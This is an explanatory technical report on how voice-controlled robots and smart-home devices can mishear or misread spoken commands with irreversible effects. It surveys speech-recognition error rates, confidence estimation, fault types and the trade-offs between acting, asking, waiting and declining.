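# How embodied assistants should handle misheard or ambiguous spoken commands with irreversible effects

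## What can go wrong between a spoken command and a physical action?

An embodied assistant is a machine that takes spoken requests and acts physically. Examples include home robots, assistive arms, powered wheelchairs, voice-controlled cars, and the locks, lights and plugs of a smart home. Speech is often the fastest way to direct such a machine, as Marge, Espy-Wilson and colleagues argue in *Spoken Language Interaction with Robots* (2021), a set of research recommendations from a US National Science Foundation workshop. They see uses in healthcare, education, search and rescue, and the household. Voice control also helps some people live more independently. In *Working with Troubles and Failures in Conversation between Humans and Robots*, Förster, Romeo and colleagues describe a disabled man who uses an Amazon Echo to control lights and plugs at home.

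Embodied assistants sometimes get a command wrong, and some of their actions can't be undone. For example, a home robot's owner might say "Don't shred the papers on the desk", and the robot's software might miss the word "Don't". Every other part of the system may then work perfectly, and the robot will find the desk, gather the papers and shred them.

### From microphone to movement

In the conventional design, a command passes through a chain of separate programs. Audio software filters out echo and background noise and detects when someone is speaking. If it starts recording a fraction of a second late, an opening "don't" never reaches speech recognition, which turns the recording into a transcript. For a command to shred the papers on a desk, another program identifies the action (shred) and the object (whatever papers the camera can find there). A planner turns that into physical steps,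 such as driving to the desk, grasping the stack and carrying it to the shredder, and a controller turns each step into motor commands.

*Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) documents a working chain of this kind. Its software sends live microphone audio to the transcription service AssemblyAI and publishes the text for a robot arm to use. The word "STOP" halts the arm, and only "OKAY" restarts it. The paper lists spoken confirmation of commands as a future addition.

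A bare transcript of a spoken command omits other versions of what the speaker might have said, along with tone of voice and any sign that two people were talking at once. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that act on speech, describes some older dialogue systems that passed along several competing versions. In such a system, "don't shred" could be kept as the second choice and give later stages grounds for delaying the action. According to *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (Latif, Sandu and colleagues, 2026), current voice agents, most of which have no body, do not pass on uncertainty about the words or represent the consequences of a wrong action.

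Other models take in audio directly. *Late Breaking Results* (Nan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one that maps speech to robot movement without a transcript. On simulated manipulation tasks with synthetic voices, it started moving after 109 milliseconds, compared with 324 for a pipeline that transcribed the speech first. It completed 89% and 86% of the tasks in two test sets, while the pipeline completed about 95% in both. For an irreversible action such as shredding a document, saving a fifth of a second doesn't justify that drop. The model also produces no sentence that a person or a second program could check for a missing "don't". According to Xu and colleagues, direct audio can keep cues that a transcript loses, but it makes the decision harder to inspect. Some audio models write running text alongside the sound, which makes part of the process visible again.

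In either design, a guess about the speaker's meaning stops being provisional at the point where other parts of the system begin to rely on it. Xu and colleagues call this point the commitment boundary. An assistant can cross it in stages. The robot has committed to very little when it drives to the desk, but to nearly everything once it feeds in the first sheet.

### Four faults

The shredding command is a case of *mishearing*, in which the machine's version of the words differs from what the speaker said. Real examples tend to make less sense. *A Way Out of Dead End Situations in Dialogue Systems* (Holzapfel and Gieselmann, 2004) reports on recordings of people talking to a household robot in Karlsruhe. The recogniser turned "that one" into "fetch wine", "eight persons" into "take espresso" and "of course with dessert" into "put forks please there". It also mistook lip smacks and breathing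 for speech. Recognisers have improved greatly since then, though how often they fail still depends heavily on the speaker and the room. As was true then, only some mishearings are obvious from the words and their context. The Karlsruhe robot had just asked which lamp to switch on, so its software could notice that "fetch wine" didn't answer the question. "Shred the papers on the desk" is fluent and sensible, and nothing in the sentence shows that a word is missing.

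With *ambiguity*, the machine hears the words correctly, but they fit more than one action, object or place. In *CATWAY*, a method for deciding when a robot should follow an instruction, Derner (2026) gives the example "Put a bolt in tray 1" in a workshop that stocks three types of bolt. Similarly, "shred the papers" is ambiguous even when transcribed correctly if the desk holds a pile of junk mail and a pile of contracts. The scene can also change while the robot is on its way, so that "the one on the left" no longer picks out the object the speaker meant.

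Ambiguity is easy to confuse with other problems in a command. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes three problems using the example "wash the cup". A plan that mixes incompatible cleaning agents breaks a safety rule, a cup out of reach makes the task infeasible, and a shelf with several cups leaves the target unknown. The assistant needs to look again or ask the speaker only when the target is unknown, and in the other two cases it needs a different plan.

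An assistant may also act on speech that was not meant for it, which is a problem of *addressedness*. Latif and colleagues imagine a television saying "Order more milk" and an assistant placing the order. In the shredding case, one colleague might tell another to shred the papers while the robot is within earshot. Better speech recognition does not help, because the words have already been transcribed correctly. Authority is a related problem. A guest who says "Unlock the door" may well be talking to the lock but have no right to open it. Recognising the voice does not settle that either, because a familiar speaker may still lack permission for a particular action.

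The last fault is *acting before the speaker has finished*. Latif and colleagues give the example "Fifty, sorry, fifteen", where an agent that acts too soon acts on "fifty". Designers accept some of this risk to save time. Khan (2026), in *EarlyCommit*, considers a request that opens "could you grab the red cup" and then describes where the cup is and where to bring it. If the table holds one red cup, a human helper knows the target at the sixth of 21 words and starts reaching, with more than four seconds of talk still to come. In Khan's tests, which fed written instructions to the software and used no physical robot, committing early saved about 0.8 seconds on a plainly worded instruction. That seems worth the risk for fetching a cup, but it is not for "Shred the papers on the desk once I've copied them", where the crucial condition comes last.

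The faults can occur together, and acting is right only if none has occurred. Even when the recording is clear, confidence that a command is safe to follow cannot exceed confidence that the speaker was addressing the machine.

### What makes an action irreversible

An action is irreversible in a given situation if nobody can undo its effects, or nobody can undo them before they cause harm. For example, a driver can turn headlights back on with a touch, but when a voice command turned off the headlights of a Lynk & Co car, the car crashed before they were back on.

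Several recent papers rate reversibility on a scale instead of treating it as a yes-or-no question. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of software agents into five levels, from those that change nothing to those that no backup can reverse, such as disclosing information to outsiders. It sets three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly: a full record of that state exists, whoever acted can restore it without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Shredding a signed contract fails the first two, because a scan preserves the wording but not the ink signature, and no home robot can reassemble the strips.

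*Revisable by Design* (2026), also about software agents, grades actions by the cost of undoing them: none, a small cost, an unavoidable cost of compensation, or no remedy at any cost. That cost depends on circumstances. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) works through an online order in which most steps cost one unit and returning a delivered item costs ten. Getting back to a full shopping basket can cost as little as three units before the order ships, but costs at least twelve afterwards. The item may also keep selling out while the agent tries to put it back in the basket, so the cost has no upper limit.

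Robots show the same dependence on surroundings. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, simulated a robot arm learning to move objects around a table, where anything that fell off landed out of reach. As they moved the targets closer to the edge, the share of trials that ended with the arm unable to recover rose from 10% to 95%. When they added a shelf just below the edge, objects left the table as often as before, but the arm could recover every time.

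An assistant needs some estimate of how severe a loss would be, as well as how permanent. Shredding a takeaway menu is as permanent as shredding a will but usually matters far less, and a spill that someone can mop up may already have scalded a child.

### Act, ask, wait or decline

A machine can respond to a doubtful command in four ways: act, ask, wait for more speech or a better view, or decline. It can ask for confirmation of one reading ("Shred the papers on the desk?") or ask a clarification question that offers a choice ("The pile by the lamp or the one by the keyboard?"). Declining means not carrying out the command, and saying so if someone is expecting an answer. If the voice came from a television, the machine should stay quiet. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026), a report on a current speech model, describes similar options for an assistant without a body.

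Each response causes a different problem when it is the wrong one. If the robot acts wrongly, whatever the action destroys is lost. A needless question takes a few seconds and tries the speaker's patience, and a robot that interrupts two people to ask about a remark not meant for it is a nuisance. Waiting too long slows every exchange, and the chance to act may pass. Refusing a reasonable command makes the robot useless, which is worse for someone who cannot reach the light switch themselves.

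Derner assigns penalties to these errors: 20 points for carrying out an unsafe instruction, 5 for carrying out an ambiguous one, 4 for refusing a clear one, and 1 for asking about a clear one. Asking about an unsafe instruction carries a 2-point penalty, because a person who insists may talk the robot into it. The values are preferences for an operator to set, not measurements of harm, and Derner tested them on written instructions. Still, the ordering looks right for the shredder, because a needless question takes little time, a needless refusal is irritating, and wrongly shredding a contract is far worse than either.

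Unlike commands with irreversible effects, "stop" is safer to obey at once than to confirm first. A false alarm causes a pause, but someone may be injured while the robot asks "Did you say stop?" The robot arm that halts on "STOP" and stays still until it hears "OKAY" handles this correctly.

### How much understanding is enough

People face the same choice whenever they talk. In *Contributing to Discourse*, an influential account of how they handle it, the psychologists Clark and Schaefer (1989) argue that saying a sentence is not enough to communicate it. Speaker and listener work together until both believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". This *grounding criterion* requires as much evidence of understanding as the current purpose needs. It does not require certainty, and Clark and Brennan (1991) add, in *Grounding in communication*, that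 understanding can never be perfect.

Using recordings of casual British conversation, Clark and Schaefer rank the evidence that a listener has understood roughly from weak to strong. The weakest forms are continued attention and a fitting reply. "Uh huh" is stronger, a paraphrase is stronger still, and repeating the speaker's exact words is strongest. In one exchange, a speaker gives the book number "F six two", the listener repeats it, and the speaker says yes. People try to keep their joint effort low, so they save word-for-word repetition for things like telephone numbers.

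The account also separates hearing from understanding. A listener may fail to notice that anyone spoke, notice without catching the words, catch the words without grasping what the speaker meant, or understand. The robot that lost "don't" noticed the speech but misheard it, then proceeded as if it had understood. The robot looking at two piles of paper heard correctly but does not know what to do.

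Traum, in *On Clark and Schaefer's Contribution Model and its applicability to Human-Computer Collaboration*, finds the model's main ideas directly useful to designers but its details poorly suited to direct implementation. The Karlsruhe team adopted the grounding criterion for its household robot and chose an optimistic strategy because confirming everything makes conversation very unnatural. That was reasonable for a robot that fetched cups and switched on lamps. By the same criterion, a robot with access to a shredder should require stronger evidence that it has understood a command before shredding anything.

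People in conversation can usually rely on weak evidence that they have understood each other, because mistakes are easy to repair afterwards. In one of Clark and Schaefer's recordings, a man asks who "evaluates" a property, gets an answer about surveyors, and says no, he meant who decides the asking price. They drop the wrong answer and carry on. A chatbot's mistaken text reply can be repaired the same way if the reader spots it before relying on it. A physical command doesn't offer the same chance for repair, because the robot shows how it understood the request by carrying it out. If it shreds the wrong papers, their owner may first learn of the mistake from the sound of the shredder.

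The robot's own motors also add noise to what its microphones pick up, and a moving arm needs time to stop. Xu and colleagues describe a robot system, MIRA, that predicts its movements well ahead but releases only a short stretch at a time, so a late "no" can still cancel the rest. That would help while the robot is reaching for the papers, but hardly at all once the first sheet is in the shredder.

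## How often do machines mishear, and which mistakes change what they do?

Researchers usually measure mishearing with the *word error rate*. They line up the recogniser's transcript with a correct one and count the wrong words (substitutions, S), the missing words (deletions, D) and the extra words (insertions, I). They then divide the total by N, the number of words the person spoke:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

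Suppose a robot's owner says "Don't shred the papers on the desk" and the recogniser drops "Don't", reversing the command. That is one deletion in seven words, an error rate of 14%. Dropping "Please" from "Please shred the papers on the desk" gives the same rate, though it doesn't change what the robot should do. Some benchmarks expand "don't" to "do not" before counting, which would raise the first rate to two words in eight, or 25%, but dropping a harmless "I'm" would also count as two errors.

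A transcript with a lower word error rate can distort the meaning more. Zheng, Phukon and colleagues (2025), in *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge*, give the example of someone asking "how do you spell exercise". One recogniser produced "how do you feel exercise", which has an error rate of 20%. Another produced "how to spell exercise", which keeps the meaning but has an error rate of 40%. Across 29 systems, though, those with lower word error rates strongly tended to score higher on a separate measure of how much meaning was preserved (a correlation of -0.96). Word error rate is therefore useful for choosing between recognisers, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular command kept its meaning.

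### Clean speech and real rooms

Speech recognisers now do very well on clear recordings. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng et al., 2025) compares 86 of them on public test sets. As of 27 March 2026, the best was Cohere Labs Transcribe, with an average word error rate of 5.42% on short English recordings, and the rest of the top ten were within 0.7 percentage points of it. The recordings come from audiobooks, talks, meetings, financial calls and similar sources. Most were made with a microphone close to the speaker, and none are of people giving commands to a machine.

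Someone talking to a home robot is often on the other side of the room. *FFASR* (Saini, Bezzam and colleagues, 2026) tests speech recognisers on this kind of "far-field" speech. Fifteen people read sentences aloud in an echo-free chamber, and software added the echoes and background noise of 14 furnished rooms, with the speaker about four metres from the microphone on average. The 15 leading recognisers had an average error rate of 4.4% on the original recordings. In the simulated rooms, the average rose to 10.1% with faint noise, 20.5% with moderate noise and 41.3% when the noise was nearly as loud as the speech. The best system had a 28% error rate with the loudest noise. Having the speaker walk around added one to three percentage points.

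On the original recordings, all 15 systems had error rates between 3.8% and 5.4%, so a robot maker comparing them on clean speech would see almost no difference. In loud noise, the error rates ranged from 28% to 57%. Heavily compressed models, which are attractive for robots with limited onboard computing power, tended to do worst.

The rooms are simulated, but the simulation seems close to reality. When the team used acoustic measurements from a real office, error rates differed from those in a simulated copy by 1.7 points on average, though this comparison covered only one office. The test used a single microphone, which may have raised error rates, since many home devices combine several to focus on the speaker. But the speakers read from prompts, and the team discarded about a quarter of the recordings for slips, hesitations and other defects, which may have lowered error rates. Treble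 Technologies' *ASR leaderboard* still ranks new models on the same hidden recordings, but it accepts only models that anyone can download, so many commercial services are missing.

Faulty audio also increases errors. In *Back to Basics*, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) built WildASR, a benchmark of real human speech in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and tested seven recognisers on it. They altered one property of the sound at a time to isolate its effect on errors. Clipping, in which an overloaded microphone flattens the loudest parts of the signal, raised the average English error rate from 4.1% to 15.6% on read sentences and from 19.9% to 30.6% on conversation. Short bursts of noise between stretches of speech had little effect on read English but raised the rate on conversational English to 87.6%. Human listeners got only 4.7% of the benchmark's words wrong, so the audio still contained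 the information needed to recognise most of them.

### Differences between speakers

*Talking to Robots* (Pekarek Rosin, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) compared four speech recognisers with human-robot interaction in mind. It used eight public collections of recordings, none made with a robot, and averaged the results by type of speech.

| Type of speech | Lowest word error rate | Highest word error rate |
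|---|---|---|
| Accented | 5.9% | 10.5% |
| Spontaneous | 17.6% | 24.4% |
| Noisy | 19.1% | 31.2% |
| From children or older people | 47.7% | 148.0% |
| Impaired | 86.1% | 258.5% |

An error rate can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors but don't increase the number of words spoken. If someone says only "Stop" and the recogniser produces "Stop by the shop later", the four extra words are four errors for one spoken word, an error rate of 400%.

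The last two rows of the table show higher error rates than most users would experience, because both include recordings of speech therapy with children who have a cleft lip and palate, many of them saying a single word or syllable. Error rates on those recordings ran from 170% to 668% and raised the averages. On recordings from people with cerebral palsy or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, the four systems had error rates between 26% and 32%. That is still far too high for a machine that takes irreversible actions on speech alone. The team also found that recognisers often coped with one difficulty, such as an accent, but did much worse when noise or a speech impairment was added.

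Tay and colleagues tested seven newer systems and found the same weakness with children. The systems got between 18% and 29% of the words wrong in English-speaking children's speech, compared with 2% to 7% for people with foreign accents and under 3% for people over 50. The results for over-50s are encouraging, but the typical user of a care robot is older than 50. The results also didn't carry over to Chinese, where the same systems got between 19% and 53% of older people's words wrong.

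Robots may mishear people with dementia more often. *In-Home Social Robots Design for Cognitive Stimulation Therapy in Dementia Care* (2025) describes sessions in which five people with mild to moderate dementia answered questions from a robot called Misty. Its speech recognition worked less well for them than for healthy speakers, often because they spoke quietly, mumbled or paused partway through an answer. Five people are too few to give a reliable error rate, but quiet speech and long pauses would cause the same difficulty for a robot taking commands.

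Tests that use artificial voices can miss these differences. Tay and colleagues had a speech generator read out the same sentences as the English-speaking children, in a childlike voice. Whisper Large v3, a widely used recogniser from OpenAI, had an error rate of 3.7% on the artificial voices and 21.7% on the real children. Many tests of voice agents use generated speech because it is cheap, so they probably overstate how well the systems perform.

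Recent progress is clearest for impaired speech. The Speech Accessibility Project, based at the University of Illinois, collects recordings from people whose disabilities affect their voices. For a 2025 competition, it shared recordings from more than 500 people, most with Parkinson's disease. According to Zheng and colleagues, the best freely available recogniser they tried had an error rate of 17.8% on the final test without further training. The winning team, from Toyohashi University of Technology in Japan, cut this to 8.1%, mainly by training an existing recogniser on the project's recordings. Nobody in the test set appeared in the training data, so the improvement doesn't depend on training the recogniser on each user's voice.

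The organisers capped each recording's error rate at 100%, which made the scoring slightly generous. The average also hides large differences between people. For speakers with Parkinson's, the winning system's average error rate was 9.6%, with a standard deviation of 14 points, so some must have fared much worse. A wheelchair maker would need to test the recogniser with the person who will use the chair.

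### Short commands and invented words

Commands to machines are often very short, and speech recognisers do badly on short recordings. Tay and colleagues collected English utterances of fewer than six words, lasting 1.2 seconds on average. The seven recognisers tested had error rates from 39% to 74%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did worst, even though it had the lowest error rate of the seven on speech from English-speaking children.

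They suggest several reasons why short recordings are hard to recognise. A short recording contains little sound, and if the software misjudges where speech starts or ends, it can lose a large part of the command. Recognisers also learn which words tend to follow each other, and when there is little sound to identify the words, they may add a likely phrase that nobody said. Developers often remove very short clips from training data, so the models are trained on few of them. By a separate measure of invented meaning, the seven systems made up content in roughly 20% to 39% of the short English utterances.

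Speech recognition was more accurate in a test with a real robot arm. In *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots*, three people each gave the arm 30 commands, and the speech software recognised and passed on 97.9% correctly. It made no errors on short commands, including every "STOP", and only a few on longer instructions. The setting probably explains the difference from WildASR. The arm's three users were cooperative and worked through a prepared list, while the short utterances in WildASR include greetings and murmurs like "hmm" as well as commands. The arm's results are good evidence for a similar workbench, but a kitchen with children and a television is much closer to the conditions in WildASR.

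Interrupted speech can also lead a recogniser to invent words. When Tay and colleagues cut off English recordings partway through a sentence or word, the systems made up content in 6% to 12% of cases. The researchers give the example of "delete" becoming "delete all". A robot owner who says "Shred the" and then changes their mind could face the same problem, because "Shred the papers" is a natural completion.

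Recognisers sometimes transcribe noise as speech. In the loudest of the simulated rooms, the smallest versions of Whisper had error rates of 117% and 137%. Saini and colleagues found repeated phrases and whole made-up sentences in the transcripts where the recording contained only noise or very faint speech. Pekarek Rosin and colleagues saw recognisers mistake the language and transcribe English as random strings of Arabic or Korean characters. Those errors are easy to catch, since no planner should accept such a string as a command, but a made-up sentence in fluent English is much more dangerous because it could pass for a real one.

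The recogniser's design affects its error rate. On the children's speech therapy recordings, the Parakeet model had an error rate of 170%, compared with 668% for Canary, and the researchers think Parakeet's method of generating text limits how much it can make up. Newer systems still add words, though. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a November study of dictation software, found that extra words were the largest source of error for most of the systems tested on English speech in quiet conditions. For Google's Gemini, extra words came to 3.7% of the words in the script, wrong words to 2.1% and missing words to 1.1%. The study compared transcripts with a script, so speakers may actually have said some of the extra words. Missing words, which would include a dropped "don't", were Gemini's least common error, but it still missed about one word in ninety.

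### How small rates add up

A machine that mishears a small share of commands will still make mistakes regularly if people use it every day. Asano, Hassan and colleagues (2025) ran a service on Amazon Alexa that guided people through recipes and home repairs. For *Contextual ASR Error Handling with LLMs Augmentation for Goal-Oriented Conversational AI*, they sampled thousands of conversations from March to August 2023, and one researcher checked the transcripts by hand. Recognition errors appeared in only 4.1% of utterances but in 18.2% of conversations.

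If each utterance has the same chance *p* of an error, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in *n* utterances is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 4.1% and eight utterances, about the usual length of a conversation with this service, the chance is 28%. The actual figure is lower, at 18.2%, which suggests that errors cluster in some conversations, perhaps because of a noisy kitchen or a voice the recogniser handles badly. Differences in conversation length would also lower the figure.

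About half the errors occurred while people were searching for a task, when they could say almost anything. For example, the recogniser turned "How to tune electric guitar" into "Cartoon electric guitar". Another 17% occurred while people were picking from a list of results, and 13% while they were following the steps. The study doesn't give the number of utterances at each stage, so we can't work out the error rate for each. But a recogniser can mishear an open-ended request in more ways than it can mishear "next" or "option two".

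At a rate of 4.1%, a household robot given 20 commands a day would mishear about 300 a year. If one command in a hundred had irreversible effects, the robot would mishear about three of those a year. Recognisers have improved since 2023, but commands are harder to recognise for a robot across the room than for a smart speaker on the kitchen counter. Most of the 300 errors would be harmless, so the annual damage depends on which words the robot mishears.

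### Which mistakes change the action

Some newer measures grade errors by their consequences. *SITAR* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors that affect only the wording, errors that change how a listener takes the message but not its intended outcome, and errors that change the outcome. Hearing "depart at fifty" for "depart at fifteen" changes only one word but gets the departure time wrong.

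Wang, Su and Xiong (2026), in *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, directly tested how recognition errors affect actions, using a software agent with no body. The agent turned each request into a command for another program, such as setting a thermostat to 22 degrees. In one experiment, they changed a single word or phrase in each of 210 written requests, varying the type of word. They also examined the errors that three real recognisers made on generated speech and counted how often a wrong action followed.

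| What the error affected | Drop in correct actions after one deliberate change (percentage points) | Real recognition errors followed by a wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| Negation, such as "don't" | 25.7 | 20 of 42 (48%) |
| Numbers, times and dates | 21.9 | 35 of 104 (34%) |
| Names of people, places and products | 17.1 | 37 of 128 (29%) |
| Words that identify the action | 12.4 | 23 of 87 (26%) |
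| Other details of the request | 9.5 | 29 of 159 (18%) |
| Small grammatical words, such as "the" | 2.9 | 19 of 201 (9%) |
| Other words | 1.4 | 17 of 236 (7%) |

The ranking was the same in both columns. However, some real transcripts contained several errors, so the right-hand column can't show that a particular word caused the failure. A second agent, built on a different language model, produced the same ranking for the deliberate changes.

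Lost negation did the most damage per error, but it was also the least common, so errors in numbers and names preceded more wrong actions in total. Negation still deserves special attention in irreversible commands, because losing it makes the machine do what the speaker ruled out. *Beyond WER* (2026), a study of software that takes notes for doctors, proposes a separate negation error rate, the share of consultations in which the transcript reverses a medical finding, such as "no fever" becoming "fever". Makers of home robots could count reversed commands in the same way.

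Misheard *numbers* are dangerous because they usually make as much sense as the right ones. The agent may choose the correct action but carry it out with the wrong value. This was the most common result when a deliberate change to a request caused an error, accounting for 103 of 216 cases. A thermostat set to 32 degrees instead of 22 is easy to correct if somebody is home to notice, but an extra dose from a medicine dispenser may not be.

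A robot is more likely to notice a mistake in *the name of an object*, because it can look for the object. If the transcript mentions a "lantern" and the desk holds only a letter, something has gone wrong. This check fails when the intended object and the misheard one are both present, and people often keep similar things together. A robot that mishears "contracts" as "contacts" might find a printed list of contacts on the same desk and shred it.

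An *invented command* may make the machine act when nobody wanted anything done. Wang and colleagues included 54 requests that called for no action. The agent handled 48 correctly when given a perfect transcript, and between 44 and 46 with the three recognisers. The sample was small, and the test didn't include the noise that leads recognisers to make up whole sentences. In a home, an invented command could be harder to catch than a misheard one, because nobody has just spoken to the robot and perhaps nobody is watching it.

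Both *SITAR* and the method used by Wang and colleagues require the correct transcript, so they are useful for testing a system before release but can't detect mistakes during a conversation. One alternative is to use confidence scores, which a recogniser can produce without the correct transcript.

Wang and colleagues also measured the overall rate of wrong actions, though only for a software agent. With perfect transcripts, the agent chose the correct action for 82.3% of 594 requests. With transcripts from the three recognisers, which had word error rates of 6.3% to 8.1%, it was correct for 71.9% to 74.9%. This drop of 7.4 to 10.4 percentage points was slightly larger than the word error rates, which is possible because one wrong word can make the agent choose the wrong action. The agent itself caused more of the failures, since it got 17.7% of requests wrong even with perfect transcripts.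 It used a small language model, and a stronger one would probably do better. Recognition was probably easier than it would be with real speakers because the voices were generated.

There seems to be no comparable figure for machines that act physically in everyday use. Xu and colleagues report that the evidence for such systems comes from driving simulators, fairly short laboratory sessions and a few supervised workplaces. The robot arm study measured how many commands reached the planner correctly, not how many movements matched what the speaker wanted. Jia and Lemon's study comes closer, but it examined unsafe plans rather than movements.

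A direct measurement would have to record both what people said and what the machine then did, over a great many commands. Even if the robot arm had carried out all 90 of its test commands correctly, that would show with 95% confidence only that its error rate was below about 3%. Showing with the same confidence that a machine wrongly carries out fewer than one irreversible command in a thousand would take about 3,000 such commands without an error.

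## How can an assistant tell that a command is uncertain?

To estimate how likely it is to have misunderstood a live command, a robot has to use signals that reveal different faults: the recogniser's scores, the sound of the voice, what its cameras show and how many actions the words could fit.

### Confidence in each word

Most recognisers build words from fragments of text called tokens. At each step, the recogniser scores every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and picks a token. The probability of that token is the recogniser's confidence in it, and confidence in a whole word is commonly calculated by averaging over the word's tokens. If a recogniser builds "shredder" from "shred" at 0.96 and "der" at 0.84, its confidence in the word is 0.90.

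If the recogniser is well calibrated, nine in ten words with that confidence are right. To measure how far a recogniser falls short, researchers sort its words into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its words that were correct:

expected calibration error = Σ (nₖ / n) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of words in group k, and n is the total number of words.

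Jia and Van hamme (2026), in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, trained a recogniser on audiobooks. On other audiobooks, its word error rate was 4.6% and its calibration error was 1.67%. On recordings by American volunteers, the word error rate rose to 45.8% and the calibration error to 23.84%. In the worst group, confidence and accuracy were 47 percentage points apart. So the confidence scores became unreliable where the recogniser misheard most often, which is when a robot most needs them.

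Recognisers are poorly calibrated partly because training mostly teaches them to pick the right word, and nothing forces the accompanying probability to be accurate on unfamiliar audio. They also favour common phrases, so a likely word, such as "desk" after "Shred the papers on the", can get a high probability even if the sound was unclear or barely audible.

Confidence can also be too low. Many recognisers choose the transcript with the best total score, which may include a token that was only the second choice at its own step. Two tokens can't both have a probability above 0.5, so the second choice can't exceed that even when it is correct. Jia and Van hamme trained a small model to correct for this, using each token's score and rank. It cut the calibration error for words to 0.35% on audiobooks, but only to 18.62% on the volunteers' recordings. Training it on 20,000 recordings from the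 volunteers' collection reduced the error to 2.27%. A robot maker could probably do the same with recordings from real homes.

Noise tends to make recognisers overconfident. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, tested a version of Whisper with noise that was clearly louder than the speech. About 11% of all its tokens were wrong but had a confidence above 0.7. They reduced this to 6.6% by applying temperature scaling only to tokens that a second model flagged as probably overconfident. Temperature scaling divides the recogniser's scores by a number greater than one before converting them to probabilities, which makes the probabilities less extreme.

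That correction made the confidence scores more accurate on average but hardly improved their ability to separate right tokens from wrong ones. The *equal error rate* fell only from 28.8% to 27.8%. This is the error rate at the cutoff where a system accepts the same share of wrong tokens as it rejects of right ones, so a robot using that cutoff would still accept more than a quarter of the wrong tokens. Huo and colleagues also removed obvious made-up sentences before their analysis, so their results don't show whether confidence scores would catch a command that nobody gave.

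### Words that the recogniser dropped

Confidence scores can't reveal a missing word, because the recogniser only scores the words it produces. If it drops "Don't" from "Don't shred the papers on the desk", the remaining six words may all have high confidence because it recognised them correctly. Jia and Van hamme excluded dropped words from their experiments for this reason.

Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive for Uncertainty*, built a separate detector for words that a speech recogniser drops. It examines the recogniser's internal representation of the sound, a fraction of a second at a time, to find speech that produced no text. On artificially distorted recordings of financial calls, it caught 56% of dropped words on average, with a false alarm rate of 0.77%. It caught 92% in recordings with missing segments but only 24% in recordings with added echo, which is a serious weakness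 for a robot listening from across a room.

A word counted as dropped if the recogniser produced it from the clean recording but not from the distorted one, so the test doesn't cover words that the recogniser misses even in clean audio. Still, catching half the lost "don'ts" would improve on confidence scores, which catch none.

Peng and colleagues also trained detectors to tell apart two causes of wrong words: sound damaged by noise or a bad connection, and clear speech with an unfamiliar word or accent. The distinction matters because repeating an unfamiliar name in a quieter room won't help. Their detector caught 58% of the wrong words caused by unfamiliar speech, compared with 24% for a confidence score at the same false-alarm rate.

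*RAS* (2026) describes a recogniser that marks doubtful words in its own transcripts. Its developers compared an existing recogniser's transcripts with correct ones, replaced the wrong and extra words with a placeholder, and used the results as training examples. A transcript such as "[unclear] the papers on the desk" gives the planner a placeholder it can't act on instead of a plausible verb.

### Comparing several versions

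Speech recognisers often use *beam search*, which keeps several partial transcripts, extends each one token by token, and ranks them by total score. Developers can save the runners-up as well as the top transcript. *Ask, Don't Guess* (2026) describes one way to list the candidates, which is to take the recogniser's main transcript and add the four best-scoring alternatives that still differ from it and from each other after software standardises the text.

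The list helps a robot judge whether the uncertainty matters. If the top two candidates are "Shred the papers on the desk" and "Shred the papers on this desk", the robot can ignore the difference when there is only one desk. The difference matters far more if the second candidate starts with "Don't shred", even if the recogniser scored it much lower. The list can omit the correct transcript, and it will omit "Don't" if the microphone started recording too late to capture the word.

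Another option is to run several recognisers and see whether they agree. Latif and colleagues turn the result into a score between 0 and 1:

agreement = 1 + (Σ pⱼ log pⱼ) / log N

N is the number of recognisers, and pⱼ is the share of them that produced version j. With three recognisers, the score is 1 if all give the same transcript, 0 if each gives a different one, and about 0.42 if two produce "Shred the papers" and one produces "Don't shred the papers".

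A robot with only one recogniser can make a similar comparison. *Pisets* (2026), a transcription system for lectures and interviews, compares Whisper's transcript of the original audio with its transcript of a stretched copy. If a small change to the sound changes the words, the original transcript was probably unreliable. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, though, because recognisers trained on similar data may make the same mistake, and they all work from the same recording.

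A robot's camera can also supply evidence about what was said. In an early experiment, Chang, Zhu and colleagues generated spoken household instructions and covered some words with noise (*Multimodal Speech Recognition for Language-Guided Embodied Agents*, 2023). For "Put the egg in the…", a recogniser using sound alone might guess "fridge", while one that also received the robot's camera image could use the microwave in view to guess "microwave". When noise covered all the common nouns, adding the camera image raised the share of hidden words recovered from 48.0% to 56.8% in homes from the training data, and from 48.4% to 52.0% in new homes.

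The image helped mostly with nouns and sometimes made recovery of other words worse. A camera can show whether there are papers on the desk, but nothing visible corresponds to "don't". Using the image to fill in missing words is also risky, because a robot that sees a shredder next to the desk may overestimate the chance that the speaker said "shred".

### Was the speaker talking to the machine?

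To estimate whether speech is meant for the assistant, developers use a *device-directed speech detector*, which relies on clues such as tone of voice, wording and signals from the speech recogniser. According to Latif and colleagues, early detectors that used one kind of clue had equal error rates of 9% to 20%. This is the error rate at the cutoff where a detector wrongly accepts other speech as often as it wrongly rejects genuine requests. Developers can choose a different cutoff, and *Adaptive Knowledge Distillation for Device-Directed Speech Detection* (2025) plots both errors across a range of them. A robot with a shredder should use a strict cutoff. It would ignore more genuine requests, but its owner can repeat those.

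*Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026) describes a recent detector small enough to run on the device. Using sound alone, it accepted 83% of the speech meant for the device, and 89% of the speech it accepted was meant for the device. Adding a camera raised those figures to 93% and 97%. Its false-trigger rate was 2.1% in ordinary conditions but 7.8% with a television on. The higher rate is more relevant to home robots, because a living room with the television on is a normal place for them to work.

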